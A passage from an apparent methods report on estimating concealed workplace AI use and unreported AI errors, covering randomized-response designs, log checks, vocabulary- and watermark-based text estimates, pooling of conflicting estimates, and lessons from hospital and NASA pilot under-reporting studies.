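If the software flips 20% of "no" answers to "yes", 24% of the recorded "yes" answers come from people who meant "yes" when 6% of all respondents do, but 68% when 30% do. The earlier crosswise example gave 56% at that 30% level, and the software would have to flip a third of the "no" answers to match it. A flip rate that works for a rare kind of harassment may therefore be too low for AI use.

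The software can also fix the number of flips in advance, for example at exactly two in every ten respondents. This is called blocking, and it removes most of the noise. At equal protection for people who say "yes", blocked garbling needs about a third as many respondents as the crosswise model when the true prevalence is 30%. But someone who sees a leaked block of ten with nine "yes" records knows that at least seven of those people actually answered "yes".

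In laboratory experiments, Chassang and Zehnder found that hard garbling improved on direct questions, but randomized response worked much better than their theory predicted. The published version, *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024), reports that behavior moved toward the theory's prediction when participants could learn from other people's experience. This matters for employers because staff who are surveyed every quarter have many chances to learn from each other. Randomized response using coin flips may still work well enough for a one-off survey.

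Hard garbling also requires more trust than a coin, because respondents can't see the software work. If the server stores the original click before garbling it, respondents have no protection.

### Harassment at a garment maker

Boudreau and colleagues ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory, at a large Bangladeshi garment maker whose senior managers wanted to hear about workers' relations with their supervisors. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers at two plants by phone and dropped 102 interviews, almost all from one interviewer who hadn't followed the procedure for recording garbled answers.

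The study randomly assigned workers to a direct question or to hard garbling, which changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained the procedure, including that the system would record at least one in five responses as "yes". Workers then said whether their line supervisor had done any of several things to them in the past year, without saying which. The study also varied whether interviewers first chatted to build rapport and whether they asked which team the worker was on, but neither had a clear effect.

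| Conduct | Direct question, control group | Increase with hard garbling (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 | 1.1 |

In relative terms, reports rose by 45%, 290% and 271%. The last two figures are so large partly because the base is tiny. The control group's percentages imply that 6 of its 393 workers reported physical harassment and 7 reported sexual harassment. Across everyone who got a direct question, the rates were 1.9% and 2.8%, compared with 5.7% and 7.7% under hard garbling, so reports roughly tripled. The increase in percentage points is more reliable, and chance is very unlikely to explain it.

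It is harder to tell whether the extra reports are true, because the study had no record of who had experienced harassment. Its model again makes the more-is-better assumption, in this case that nobody reports harassment that didn't happen. In a later abstract, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues more carefully describe the results as statistics of "reported" harassment.

The results in the table call for caution because the increase was almost the same for all three kinds of conduct, although workers reported threats over five times as often as the others when asked directly. If about 5% of workers said "yes" to everything because the procedure confused them, the results would look much like this. They would also look like this if equal numbers of victims of each kind of conduct had stayed silent when asked directly.

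Boudreau and colleagues checked for confusion by asking two comprehension questions before the harassment questions, and 8.8% of the hard garbling group got at least one wrong. Counting all of those people as "no" reduced the increases to between 3.6 and 3.8 points, so confusion of the kind these questions detect explains only a small part of the increases. They also asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed requests for leave, and found no difference between the groups. This suggests that hard garbling didn't make workers more open in general. But it can't show whether the garbled format produces false positives, because nobody answered the leave question in that format.

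The follow-up survey is better designed for this. Boudreau and colleagues planned to ask 5,377 workers, under both methods, whether an accident at their factory had killed anyone, and to compare the answers with newspaper reports. They also planned to compare flipping rates of 20% and 1%, keeping the reassurances as similar as possible across groups. If 1% works as well as 20%, workers either value even slight deniability or respond more to the reassuring explanation than to the mathematics. The study was due to end in March 2026, according to its registry entry.

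The study's conclusions about teams are weaker than those about the total. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, and that only 8% of those teams had a second. They conclude that victims are often isolated, so a rule requiring two complaints before an investigation would miss most cases. But the average team had 53 workers, and these figures are based on about seven of them. If every team had exactly four victims, a random sample of seven workers per team would include a second victim in only 18% of the teams where it included one. Victims could therefore look isolated in the sample even if there were several on each team.

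Hard garbling may also do less for concealed AI use than for harassment. In the model that Boudreau and colleagues use, a worker with something to report says "yes" if

$$B + (1 - g)(S - pK) \ge 0,$$

where $B$ is the satisfaction of speaking up, $S$ is the benefit of having the complaint on record, $p$ is the perceived chance of a leak, and $K$ is the cost if it happens. Garbling lowers $K$ because a leaked "yes" proves less. It also makes "no" less safe, which is why the factor $(1 - g)$ appears. But if $B$ and $S$ are both zero, the worker never says "yes" while there is any cost to fear, however much the software garbles.

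Unlike victims of harassment, who have a reason to speak, employees who secretly use ChatGPT usually gain nothing by admitting it, apart from avoiding a lie. An employer can change that by making the survey useful to them, for example by promising to use the results to decide which tools to license.

### A firm of 2,000

Suppose a firm has 2,000 employees and 1,200 reply. An outside body randomly assigns 400 respondents to a direct question, 400 to the crosswise question and 400 to a double list experiment with the variances used earlier. Each group also answers a known-zero item in its own format. The results are invented.

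| Method | Answers | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Known-zero item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 48 "yes" | 12% | 9% to 15% | 0.5% |
| Crosswise model | 150 "different" | 25% | 16% to 34% | 5% |
| Double list experiment | Average difference of 0.21 | 21% | 11% to 31% | 2% |

The data don't support the conclusion a manager would probably draw, that a quarter of staff conceal AI use and half of those lie about it. The crosswise estimate is 13 points above the direct one, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. But the known-zero item suggests that about 10% of respondents answered at random. Correcting for them lowers the crosswise estimate to 22% and widens its interval to between 10% and 34%. The gap then shrinks to 10 points, with an interval from −2 to 22, so it could be due to chance. The 9-point gap between the list and direct estimates could also be due to chance.

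Twelve percent of respondents admitted to concealed use, and the true share among them is probably higher, perhaps as high as a third. Blocked hard garbling with 20% flipped would have given an interval of about 4.5 points either way with the same 400 people, if they had trusted the outside body and understood the procedure.

The 800 people who didn't reply add more uncertainty. If 22% of respondents conceal AI use, the figure for the whole firm could be 17% or 33%, depending on whether 10% or half of nonrespondents do the same. People who conceal AI use have a reason to ignore the survey, so the true figure may well be in the upper part of that range.

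A team of 40 could learn almost nothing about its own prevalence from the survey. At the same response rate, 24 members would reply, or 8 for each method. Even if all 24 answered the crosswise question, the margin of error would be 39 percentage points. If the firm ranked teams of this size, the manager of the top team would have to explain a difference that could be due to chance. Among 50 such teams, each with a true prevalence of 25%, chance alone would produce a highest estimate of about 70% and a lowest of about −20%.

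Even if the whole team answers, the crosswise model's deliberate noise alone leaves a margin of error of 27 points. A ballot box would give the exact number if all 40 voted honestly, but 38 "yes" ballots would expose nearly everyone. A sensible rule for this firm is to publish only the total, and no figures that let someone isolate a team by subtraction, such as totals for a division with and without its legal team.

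### Warning signs

With 400 crosswise respondents and a true prevalence of 5%, the estimate will be negative about 13% of the time by chance alone. An estimate as low as −10%, however, usually means that people avoided the answer that sounded incriminating. With blocked hard garbling, any negative estimate indicates a fault in the software or the data, because the records must contain at least as many "yes" answers as the software was set to add.

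A known-zero estimate well above zero is a clear warning of bias, but in a small survey an estimate near zero is only weak evidence that there is none. With 400 crosswise respondents, chance could plausibly explain a known-zero estimate of up to about 8%, so a bias of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. Using several known-zero items makes the check more sensitive.

Results that flip with the wording, as some did in Uganda, suggest that people aren't reporting a stable fact. The firm could test for this by showing half of its direct group "I kept some of my AI use from my employer" and the other half "I kept none of my AI use from my employer". If 12% agree with the first statement, about 12% should disagree with the second. With 200 people in each half, a gap of more than 6 or 7 points is a reason to distrust the item.

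Finally, some answers may come from AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little evidence of this on any survey platform it tested except Amazon Mechanical Turk, where chatbots appeared to have produced 16% of the data. Employees earn nothing by finishing a staff survey quickly, but some will still use a browser assistant to fill in a tedious one.

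The usual checks may not catch employees who have an AI model complete the survey for them, because a current model can easily solve a practice question and will answer "no" when asked about attending a fictitious training day. Its answers to the crosswise questions will be guesses, however, because it has no information about when the employee's mother was born. Identical free-text comments and implausibly fast completion are better clues. The bias could be serious because the people most likely to delegate the survey are the heaviest AI users, whose conduct the survey is meant to measure. A paper ballot at a team meeting avoids the problem.

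## Checking answers against logs and text, and combining estimates

Survey estimates depend on what people are willing to say, so an organization can check them against computer logs and finished documents, which don't rely on self-reports. These records also have gaps, and most show AI use without showing whether anyone hid it.

### What logs and chat histories miss

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
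|---|---|---|
| Network log | Which company devices connected to AI sites, and when | Phones on mobile data, home computers, AI features inside other software |
| Software log | AI apps and browser extensions on company devices | Anything on a personal device |
| Vendor's usage data | How often each licensed account used the approved tool | Personal accounts and other vendors' tools |
| Donated chat history | What a person asked and when, even on a personal account | People who decline to donate, deleted chats, other AI services |

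Logs miss concealed AI use more often than open use because someone who wants to hide it will pick up a phone instead of the company laptop. In vendors' data, a consultant who drafts memos with the licensed assistant and tells nobody looks the same as one who tells everyone. Chat histories are the most detailed record, but even among the paid crowd workers described earlier, only 14% of eligible people supplied usable ones. An employer that asked its own staff would probably get a smaller share.

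Logs are probably most useful for checking a survey. Suppose 1,000 employees say whether they used an unapproved chatbot in the past 30 days, and an outside body splits their answers by what the network log shows:

| Network log | Respondents | Said "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Used an unapproved chatbot | 200 | 60 |
| No record | 800 | 40 |

Of the 200 people in the log, 70% denied using a chatbot. If people who used one only on their phones deny it at the same rate, the 40 other "yes" answers represent about 133 users. The total is then 333, or 33%, compared with 10% from the survey alone and 20% from the log alone. If 80% of the phone users deny it, the total is 40%. The higher denial rate seems more likely for phone users, since cheaters in the dice experiment confessed far more often when they could guess that the software had recorded their roll.

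The log can't reveal false positives, because someone with no record may truthfully answer "yes" after using AI on a phone. The check also requires the outside body, at least, to link answers to names. Staff should know this before they answer, and some will answer less honestly as a result.

### Estimating AI use from text

Text can reveal AI use that an organization's logs miss, such as a report drafted with a chatbot at home. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, looked for words that suddenly became more common in 14 million abstracts of biomedical papers. They concluded that AI had processed at least 10% of the abstracts from 2024. This is a lower bound because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of those words.

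Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, developed the method further by fitting a straight line to each word's frequency in 2018–2022 and extending it to predict the word's later frequency without AI. The line for "these" predicts that 33% of abstracts from December 2025 would contain the word, but 50% did, so AI had edited at least 17% of abstracts. Some edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Only the 67% that wouldn't have contained it could show a change, which raises the lower bound to 17/67, or 25%.

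The researchers then counted papers that contained at least one word from a whole set of such marker words. If $q$ is the observed share and $p$ the predicted share without AI, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{q - p}{1 - p} = 1 - \frac{1 - q}{1 - p}.$$

The second form compares the share of papers with no marker words to the share expected without AI. In one analysis of full papers from 2025, 5% had no marker words, whereas the trend implies about 16% without AI. This gives an estimate that 68% of the papers were edited with AI. The estimate equals the true share if AI editing always adds at least one marker word to a paper that had none. To come close to meeting this condition, Holzwarth and colleagues chose the set of words that gave the highest estimate while keeping the standard error below 2.5 percentage points.

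The best set of words gives an estimate that 77% of full papers in 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing, rising to 89% in December. The December estimate for abstracts is 68%. In simulations, the method came within 2 percentage points of the true share. But the simulations used the correct human word frequencies, so they didn't test the riskiest step, extending the line to estimate those frequencies.

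The 89% is the share of papers with any AI-assisted writing, including translation and copyediting, so it could be much higher than the share of authors who use AI. If every paper had five authors and each had an independent 36% chance of using AI on it, 89% of papers would show some use. The figure also doesn't measure concealment, which an employer can estimate only with a record of disclosure. If staff label 20% of reports as AI-assisted and text analysis suggests that 50% are, about 30% of reports contain undisclosed AI writing.

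A company would also need its own documents from before 2023 as a baseline, because vocabulary differs between groups. Holzwarth and colleagues found that even before ChatGPT, marker words were more common in papers from mainly English-speaking countries. They estimated AI use in 2025 at 37% for those countries and 72% for the rest of the world.

The main alternative is a mixture estimate. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied it to peer reviews for AI conferences:

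1. They counted how often each adjective appeared in reviews written before ChatGPT.
2. They had ChatGPT review papers and counted the adjectives in its reviews.
3. They found the mixture of the two that best matched the new reviews.

If $P$ is the distribution of human text and $Q$ that of AI text, new text follows $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$, and the method finds the most likely value of $\alpha$, the AI share. The estimates ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of the text across four conferences. Reviews for *Nature* journals showed no significant sign of AI. These figures exclude most light editing, since using ChatGPT only to proofread the reviews barely raised the estimate.

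*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), applied the same approach to organizations' own writing. By its estimate, about 24% of the text on one press-release platform and 14% of the text in United Nations press releases was AI-assisted by late 2024. These are among the closest published figures to ordinary office writing, but they may include AI use that employers fully approved. The estimated share grew much more slowly from late 2023, either because adoption slowed or because AI text became harder to recognize.

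### Why a group estimate can work when a single verdict can't

Suppose the word "meticulous" appears in 2% of human-written reports and 10% of AI-written ones, and AI wrote 20% of a company's reports. A report that contains the word then has a 56% chance of being AI-written, and one that doesn't has a 19% chance. Neither is enough to accuse anyone. But in 10,000 reports, about 3.6% should contain the word, and the formula for randomized response recovers the total:

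$$\hat\pi = \frac{0.036 - 0.02}{0.10 - 0.02} = 20\%.$$

The standard error is 2.3 percentage points, and using many words instead of one makes it smaller.

When Liang, Izzo and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, their estimates of the AI share were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. The best method that classified texts one at a time was off by as much as 11.2 points on reviews from conferences it hadn't been trained on.

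The weakness is that these word frequencies have to be assumed, whereas the designer of a randomized response survey chooses its probabilities. If the assumed frequencies are wrong, the estimate is biased, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the bias. In the example, if people pick up the word from AI and now use it in 3% of their own reports, the estimate rises from 20% to 30%. If newer models use the word half as often, the estimate falls to 7.5%.

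Both kinds of drift are plausible, and the second is well documented. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became rarer in the abstracts of scientific preprints after March and April 2024, when researchers had publicly linked them to ChatGPT. Authors may have started deleting them. But *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, found that only some of the well-known marker words declined, which suggests that the models changed. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) tested this by having models from different years rewrite the same abstracts, and found that newer models had largely dropped both words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also reports that AI-favored words rise and fall as models develop.

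Mixture estimates are especially sensitive to which model and prompt produced the sample of AI text they rely on. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such estimates for computer science abstracts from early 2024, 35% and 18%. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives 66% to 90% for 2026 if authors had AI rewrite their drafts, and 77% to 97% if AI wrote the abstracts. The uncertainty range for the second scenario runs from 58% to above 100%, and the study presents all these figures as scenarios, not estimates of prevalence.

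Excess-vocabulary counts avoid this problem but depend on a prediction of how people would write without AI. In the 68% example, the prediction was that 84% of papers would contain a marker word without AI. If changes in people's own writing had raised that share to 90%, the estimate would be 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues accept that people may copy AI's words or avoid them, and say it is unclear which effect is stronger. They take some reassurance from surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance. That survey supports their estimate only loosely, because it measured the share of people who use AI, not the share of papers written with it.

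Because models change, an employer could have current ones rewrite a sample of its old documents every few months. A few hundred new texts that staff write without AI would show whether their own style has changed too.

### A watermark that protects the writer

A watermark can identify AI text that has no recognizable style. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one that the company is adding to comply with the EU AI Act. When several words would work equally well, a secret key helps determine which one Claude uses, and anyone with the key can later check for the pattern. The watermark doesn't identify the user, but an employer usually knows who submitted a memo and could check it with the detection service Anthropic plans to offer. Staff who fear detection have a reason to rewrite the text, which removes the watermark.

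Han and Hashimoto designed a watermark that is deliberately too weak to expose a single text:

1. The model writes a complete response.
2. A secret key assigns the response a color, green or red, each with a probability of 50%.
3. If the response is green, the software releases it. If it is red, the software releases it with probability $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and otherwise has the model write another one, up to a limit of 20.

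With $\varepsilon = 1$, the software releases a red response 37% of the time, so about 73% of watermarked texts are green, compared with 50% of all other texts. If $h$ is the share of green texts in a collection, the share of watermarked texts is roughly

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{h - 0.5}{0.731 - 0.5}.$$

If 55% of 2,000 reports are green, AI wrote an estimated 22% of them, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Green is weak evidence about any single report. A manager who thought there was a 30% chance that AI wrote a report should raise that only to 39% on learning that it is green. The guarantee covers only the watermark, so clichés typical of AI can still reveal that an author used it.

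In tests with 2,000 web texts and $\varepsilon = 1$, the mean squared error was 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4.4 percentage points. The average bias was 0.4 points. With 100 essays on a single topic and $\varepsilon = 2$, the typical error was 10.6 points. Results were worse for computer code, probably because there are fewer ways to write the same program, which leaves fewer choices for the key to influence. The tests used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the unwatermarked texts came from the same models rather than from people.

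To use this at work, an employer would need every AI provider its staff use to cooperate, and someone trustworthy to hold the keys. The text also has to stay unedited, because changing one word in the part the key is applied to gives the text a new random color. If staff edit half of their AI-written reports, the estimate falls by about half. Anthropic says its watermark will probably survive light editing, at least in part.

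The protection also weakens when one person uses the model repeatedly. If an employee submits 50 unedited AI reports, about 37 will be green. By chance, about 25 would be green, and rarely more than 32. An employer with the key and an archive of signed documents could therefore identify its heaviest AI users. It would be safer for an outside body to hold the key and receive one unsigned report per person.

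### Combining estimates that disagree

Estimates can be combined only if they measure the same thing. A survey counts people, a network log counts devices or accounts, and a text estimate counts documents, so an average of the three has no clear meaning.

If a source is known to err in one direction, it is better to use it as a bound. Suppose the log shows that 20% of staff used an unapproved chatbot, and a survey about the same conduct and period says 12%. The survey is too low, and averaging the two to get 16% would make the answer worse. (This assumes the log doesn't count people who opened a chatbot by accident.)

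A direct question and a list experiment can be combined if the same people answer both. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, accept every direct "yes" as true and use the list experiment only for people who said "no". If 12% say "yes" and the list experiment estimates that 10% of the others conceal their use, the total is $12 + 0.88 \times 10 = 20.8\%$. With 2,000 respondents and the variances used earlier, combining the methods reduces the standard error from 4.1 to 3.8 points. Researchers can also test the list experiment on people who said "yes", for whom it should give an estimate of about 100%.

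This doesn't help if separate methods give answers that are far apart. Suppose a large firm gets these results for concealed AI use:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 12% | 1.5 | 9% to 15% |
| Crosswise model | 20% | 2.5 | 15% to 25% |
| Ballot box | 31% | 2.5 | 26% to 36% |

At most one of these intervals can contain the true value. Each is too narrow because it covers only chance error within one method. The usual way to combine estimates, which gives more weight to the more precise ones, makes the problem worse. It gives a combined estimate of 17.7%, with an interval of 15.4% to 19.9% that contains none of the three original estimates.

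After finding this problem in the Ugandan tax data, Markhof and colleagues proposed a Bayesian hierarchical model, which adds the spread between methods to the interval. In a standard version of such a model, method $m$ gives an estimate $y_m$ with standard error $s_m$, and

$$y_m \sim N(\theta_m, s_m^2), \qquad \theta_m \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the estimate the method would give with an unlimited sample, $\mu$ is the average across methods like these, and $\tau$ measures how much the methods differ. "Bayesian" means the analyst starts with plausible ranges for $\mu$ and $\tau$ and updates them with the data.

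Suppose the analyst has no prior view of $\mu$ and thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that $\tau$ is below 10 points (a half-normal prior). The combined estimate is about 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 35%. The interval depends a lot on the prior for $\tau$, because three methods provide little information about how much methods differ in general. It would be 11% to 30% if the analyst expected half as much spread, and 1% to 40% if the analyst expected twice as much.

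Even this may be too narrow, since it assumes that the errors of different methods average out, and pooling can't correct an error that every method shares. In Kampala, all four methods' estimates were too low. Their simple average was 17%, with an interval of 2% to 33% based on their spread, while the true figure was 43%.

A more cautious approach treats the truth as one more draw from the same distribution as the methods' estimates, instead of as their average. The interval in Kampala would then have run from 0% to 52%, which does include 43%. In the example with three methods, it runs from 0% to about 48%. That range fairly describes what three conflicting surveys can establish if nobody knows which one to believe, though a manager may find it useless. Evidence about which method to trust, such as known-zero items or a comparison with logs, would narrow the range much more than a larger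 sample would.

### Does monitoring push AI use out of sight?

Checking logs and text may change the behavior it is meant to measure. For example, staff may move to their own phones, as the dismissed employee at Gloucestershire Police moved to personal accounts when the force blocked AI sites. The company's logs then show less AI use even if the true amount is the same, and company data may now be on accounts the company can't control.

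Monitoring could increase AI use. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) prove that this can happen in a mathematical model where people choose how much work to give AI and how much to disguise the result. For example, a copywriter might limit AI use because AI text sounds stale. If a detector flags stale phrases, the copywriter has to remove them to avoid a penalty. This also removes a reason to limit AI use, so the copywriter may give AI more of the work.

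This happens only for some users and under certain conditions, including that the text isn't too hard to disguise. The model doesn't estimate how common such users are, and Jagadeesan and colleagues have no workplace data. But the model does predict that words a detector penalizes will become more common when AI arrives and then decline, and they found this pattern in the abstracts of scientific preprints. If staff know which words their employer counts, an estimate based on those words could fall while AI use rises.

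The objection is strongest when monitoring leads to punishment. An employer can apply the same safeguards to logs and documents as to a staff survey, including an outside body and a promise not to discipline anyone. Some employees won't trust these safeguards, so the employer should compare several sources over time. If logged visits to AI sites halve after the employer announces monitoring, but an anonymous ballot shows as much AI use as before, people most likely switched to their phones.

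## Estimating AI failures that nobody reported

AI failures are harder to count than concealed AI use. A survey of concealed use only has to count the people who concealed it, but failures are events. One analyst may see twenty AI errors in a month, and five people may see the same one. The organization also has to decide what counts as a single failure. If an AI assistant puts the wrong tax rate into a template and staff send out 40 invoices based on it, that could be one failure or 40. And staff can't report errors they didn't notice.

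A count of failures also means little without a count of opportunities. If respondent $i$ reports $d_i$ errors in $m_i$ pieces of AI-assisted work, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

If 500 employees report 900 errors in 15,000 pieces of work, the rate is 6 errors per 100 pieces. This rate measures how often people who use AI run into errors, so it doesn't matter if two of them report the same one. An estimate of the total number of failures would count that error twice, so each report should be weighted based on how many people could have witnessed the failure.

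### Which failures a survey can reach

Indirect questions don't work for rare failures. Suppose 1% of staff have seen an AI tool send confidential data to the wrong client. If the harmless statement is true for 25% of people, the variance of the crosswise estimate is $(0.0099 + 0.75)/n$, and almost all of it comes from the noise the method deliberately adds. Getting the standard error down to a quarter of a percentage point would take about 120,000 replies. The table shows how quickly the required number of replies falls for more common experiences when the target standard error is a quarter of the true prevalence.

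| True prevalence | Standard error (points) | Crosswise replies needed | Honest direct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 121,600 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 5,100 | 300 |
| 20% | 5 | 360 | 64 |

A single list experiment with the variances used earlier would need about 480,000 people for the first row. Even in a company that large, if just 2% of respondents were careless and answered the crosswise question at random, the expected estimate would be about 2% instead of 1%.

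For rare and serious failures, it is better to search for the events themselves, in complaints, corrected invoices or system logs. Surveys can cover ordinary errors, near misses and the share of staff who kept quiet about an error. Three items for this might read:

> A. In the past 7 days, how many pieces of work did you use an AI tool for? In how many of them did you find an error in the tool's output that needed correcting?
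>
> B. In the past 30 days, did you see an AI error get past the first person who used the output, but get corrected before the work left the company? Yes / No
>
> C. In the past 90 days, I noticed an AI error in work that had already gone to a client or another team, and I did not report it.

Item A can be a direct question in most workplaces, because finding an error is nothing to be ashamed of. But people who conceal their AI use may still leave some of their work out of their answers.

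Item B defines a near miss by the action someone took in response. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), a review of a large survey of pilots, criticized questions about a "near collision" because pilots would interpret the term in different ways. It suggested asking how often a near collision had led to a specific action, such as an evasive maneuver.

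Item C concerns the respondent's own conduct, so it suits a ballot box or the crosswise model. If 20% of staff have stayed silent, 1,200 crosswise replies give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. This estimates the share of staff who stayed silent, so an organization that wants the number of unreported errors would need the item sum technique instead.

### Hospitals and drug reactions

Medicine has studied unreported failures for decades, usually by comparing voluntary reports with a more thorough search. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of 795 patients at three large US hospitals, all with well-established safety programs. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, searched each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or the use of an antidote. Each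 trigger prompted a check of whether medical care had injured the patient, and a physician had to sign off on the result.

| Method | Injuries found | Share of the 393 found by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review with triggers | 354 | 90% |
| Automatic screening of discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

At one of the hospitals, a separate team reviewed all the available information about the same patients. Judged against that review, the trigger method identified 95% of the patients who had been injured, and the voluntary reports identified none. Classen and colleagues still call their total a minimum, because they could find only what someone had written down.

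An employer could copy this method for AI failures. Triggers might include a reissued invoice, a reversed code change or a client's email pointing out a mistake. Reviewers would then check whether AI had produced the error.

Other hospital studies also find that reports miss many adverse events, but they disagree about how many. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Risberg and Sjödahl, 2014) used the same trigger method and found that 6% of the cases had reached the voluntary reporting system. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found much better coverage. Its reviewers had identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events.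 They had not captured 49% of them in any reporting or surveillance system, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) reports that in many cases staff didn't consider the event to be harm, or said it wasn't standard practice to record such events. A clearer definition of what to record might have helped in those cases, but promising anonymity wouldn't have. This matters for anyone designing an AI incident form, because staff who consider a wrong figure from a chatbot normal won't report it, even if they have nothing to fear.

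Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) describes the 2025 figure of 49% as progress, because the inspector general found in 2012 that hospitals missed 86%. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the 2025 figure would be 65% if hospitals captured none of the unclear events.

The inspector general found in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 captured events to an outside body, and that hospitals reported 5.

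Doctors also report few of the harmful drug reactions they see. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

Such a figure is too uncertain to give a useful estimate of AI failures. If 94% of failures go unreported, a company with 60 reports had 1,000 failures. At 82% it had about 330, and at 98% it had 3,000. The range from 82% to 98% covers only the middle half of the studies, and nobody knows whether the rate for AI failures would fall inside it.

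Reporting rates vary widely even for severe drug reactions. In the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% of cases still went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites studies in which doctors reported 4% of Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, but 72% of severe skin reactions at one Australian center. A company therefore can't assume that it hears about its worst AI failures, or that a reporting ratio measured for one kind of failure applies to another.

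The number of failures that occurred is also uncertain. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* puts the share of hospital inpatients injured by their care at 3% to 40%. Some of this range reflects real differences between hospitals, but the review also attributes it to the difficulty of detecting these injuries.

### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service tried to count unreported failures by survey. Between 2001 and 2004, interviewers phoned airline pilots and asked how many times they had experienced events such as bird strikes and engine failures. For most of the survey, the questions covered the previous 60 days. *The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)* (Connors, Mauro and Statler, 2012) reports 26,170 interviews and a response rate of 81% among the eligible pilots whom interviewers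 reached.

*Pilots poll offers unsettling views on safety* (Beamish, 2007) cites an anonymous source who said that bird strikes, near midair collisions and runway incursions were at least twice as common in the pilot survey as in the government's other monitoring systems. In testimony quoted by Nolan Law Group (2020), NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, mentioned a figure of about four times as many engine failures as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of, but said that nobody had properly validated the data.

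The FAA estimated that its records for 1990 to 2004 covered only about 20% of bird strikes, according to LAist. A gap that large is plausible, because a busy crew has little reason to fill out a form when a bird just leaves a smear on the fuselage.

The engine failure counts are less convincing evidence of under-reporting. The National Research Council notes that a pilot who sees signs of an engine failure in the cockpit may count it as one, even if mechanics later find that the engine was fine and an accessory had failed. The FAA's definition is narrower, so the survey would count more engine failures than the FAA even if crews reported every one. AI surveys could easily have the same problem. If staff count every made-up citation as an error while the incident form covers only errors that harmed a client, the difference between the two totals doesn't measure under-reporting.

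A few strange answers can also dominate a count of rare events. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, a chapter of the same review, gives examples. Pilots reported landing without clearance 541 times, but one pilot, who had flown fewer than 14 flights in the period, reported 303 of those landings. For total engine failures, 82 pilots reported 132 events, and two of them together reported 40. Their interviews were only about 3 in every 1,000, so a similar rate of misunderstandings or typing errors could have produced the whole count.

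The survey software could have caught some of these answers. A staff survey should reject an error count higher than the number of pieces of work and ask people to confirm any unusually high number.

Memory was another difficulty. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Safety* (2009) describes an experiment in which five pilots listed four weeks of takeoffs and landings from memory and then again from their logbooks. Based on the results, the survey's methodologist recommended asking about only one week. But in a field trial, pilots asked about one week may have reported too many events, and some pilots said they wanted to mention incidents from just before the period they were asked about. AI users have a similar record in their chat history, which a survey could ask them to open before answering item A.

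The survey also made it hard to weight reports by the number of witnesses. GAO explains that it didn't ask which aircraft an event had happened on because it wanted to protect pilots' identities. Staff surveys face the same trade-off, since asking for the project and date of each AI error would help to remove duplicates but could also identify the person who reported it.

The sample was too small to track the rarest events. One statistician who had worked on the project told GAO that tracking changes in complete engine failures would take about 40,000 pilots. Connors and colleagues could analyze changes over time for only 43 of the 91 types of event. Of these, 14 became less frequent and 2 more frequent. With 43 tests, chance alone would produce about two significant results, so the two increases may be due to chance, but it is hard to explain the 14 decreases that way.

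The survey did measure something real. Reported bird strikes peaked in summer and fall and dropped in winter, a pattern that typing errors wouldn't produce. Connors and colleagues argue that the method can reliably detect changes over time. The National Research Council agrees that biases matter less for trends if they stay constant, but it recommended against using the public version of the data for either rates or trends. Assuming constant biases is risky for AI because tools change every few months, and staff may stop reporting errors they have come to regard as normal, or start noticing errors they used to miss.

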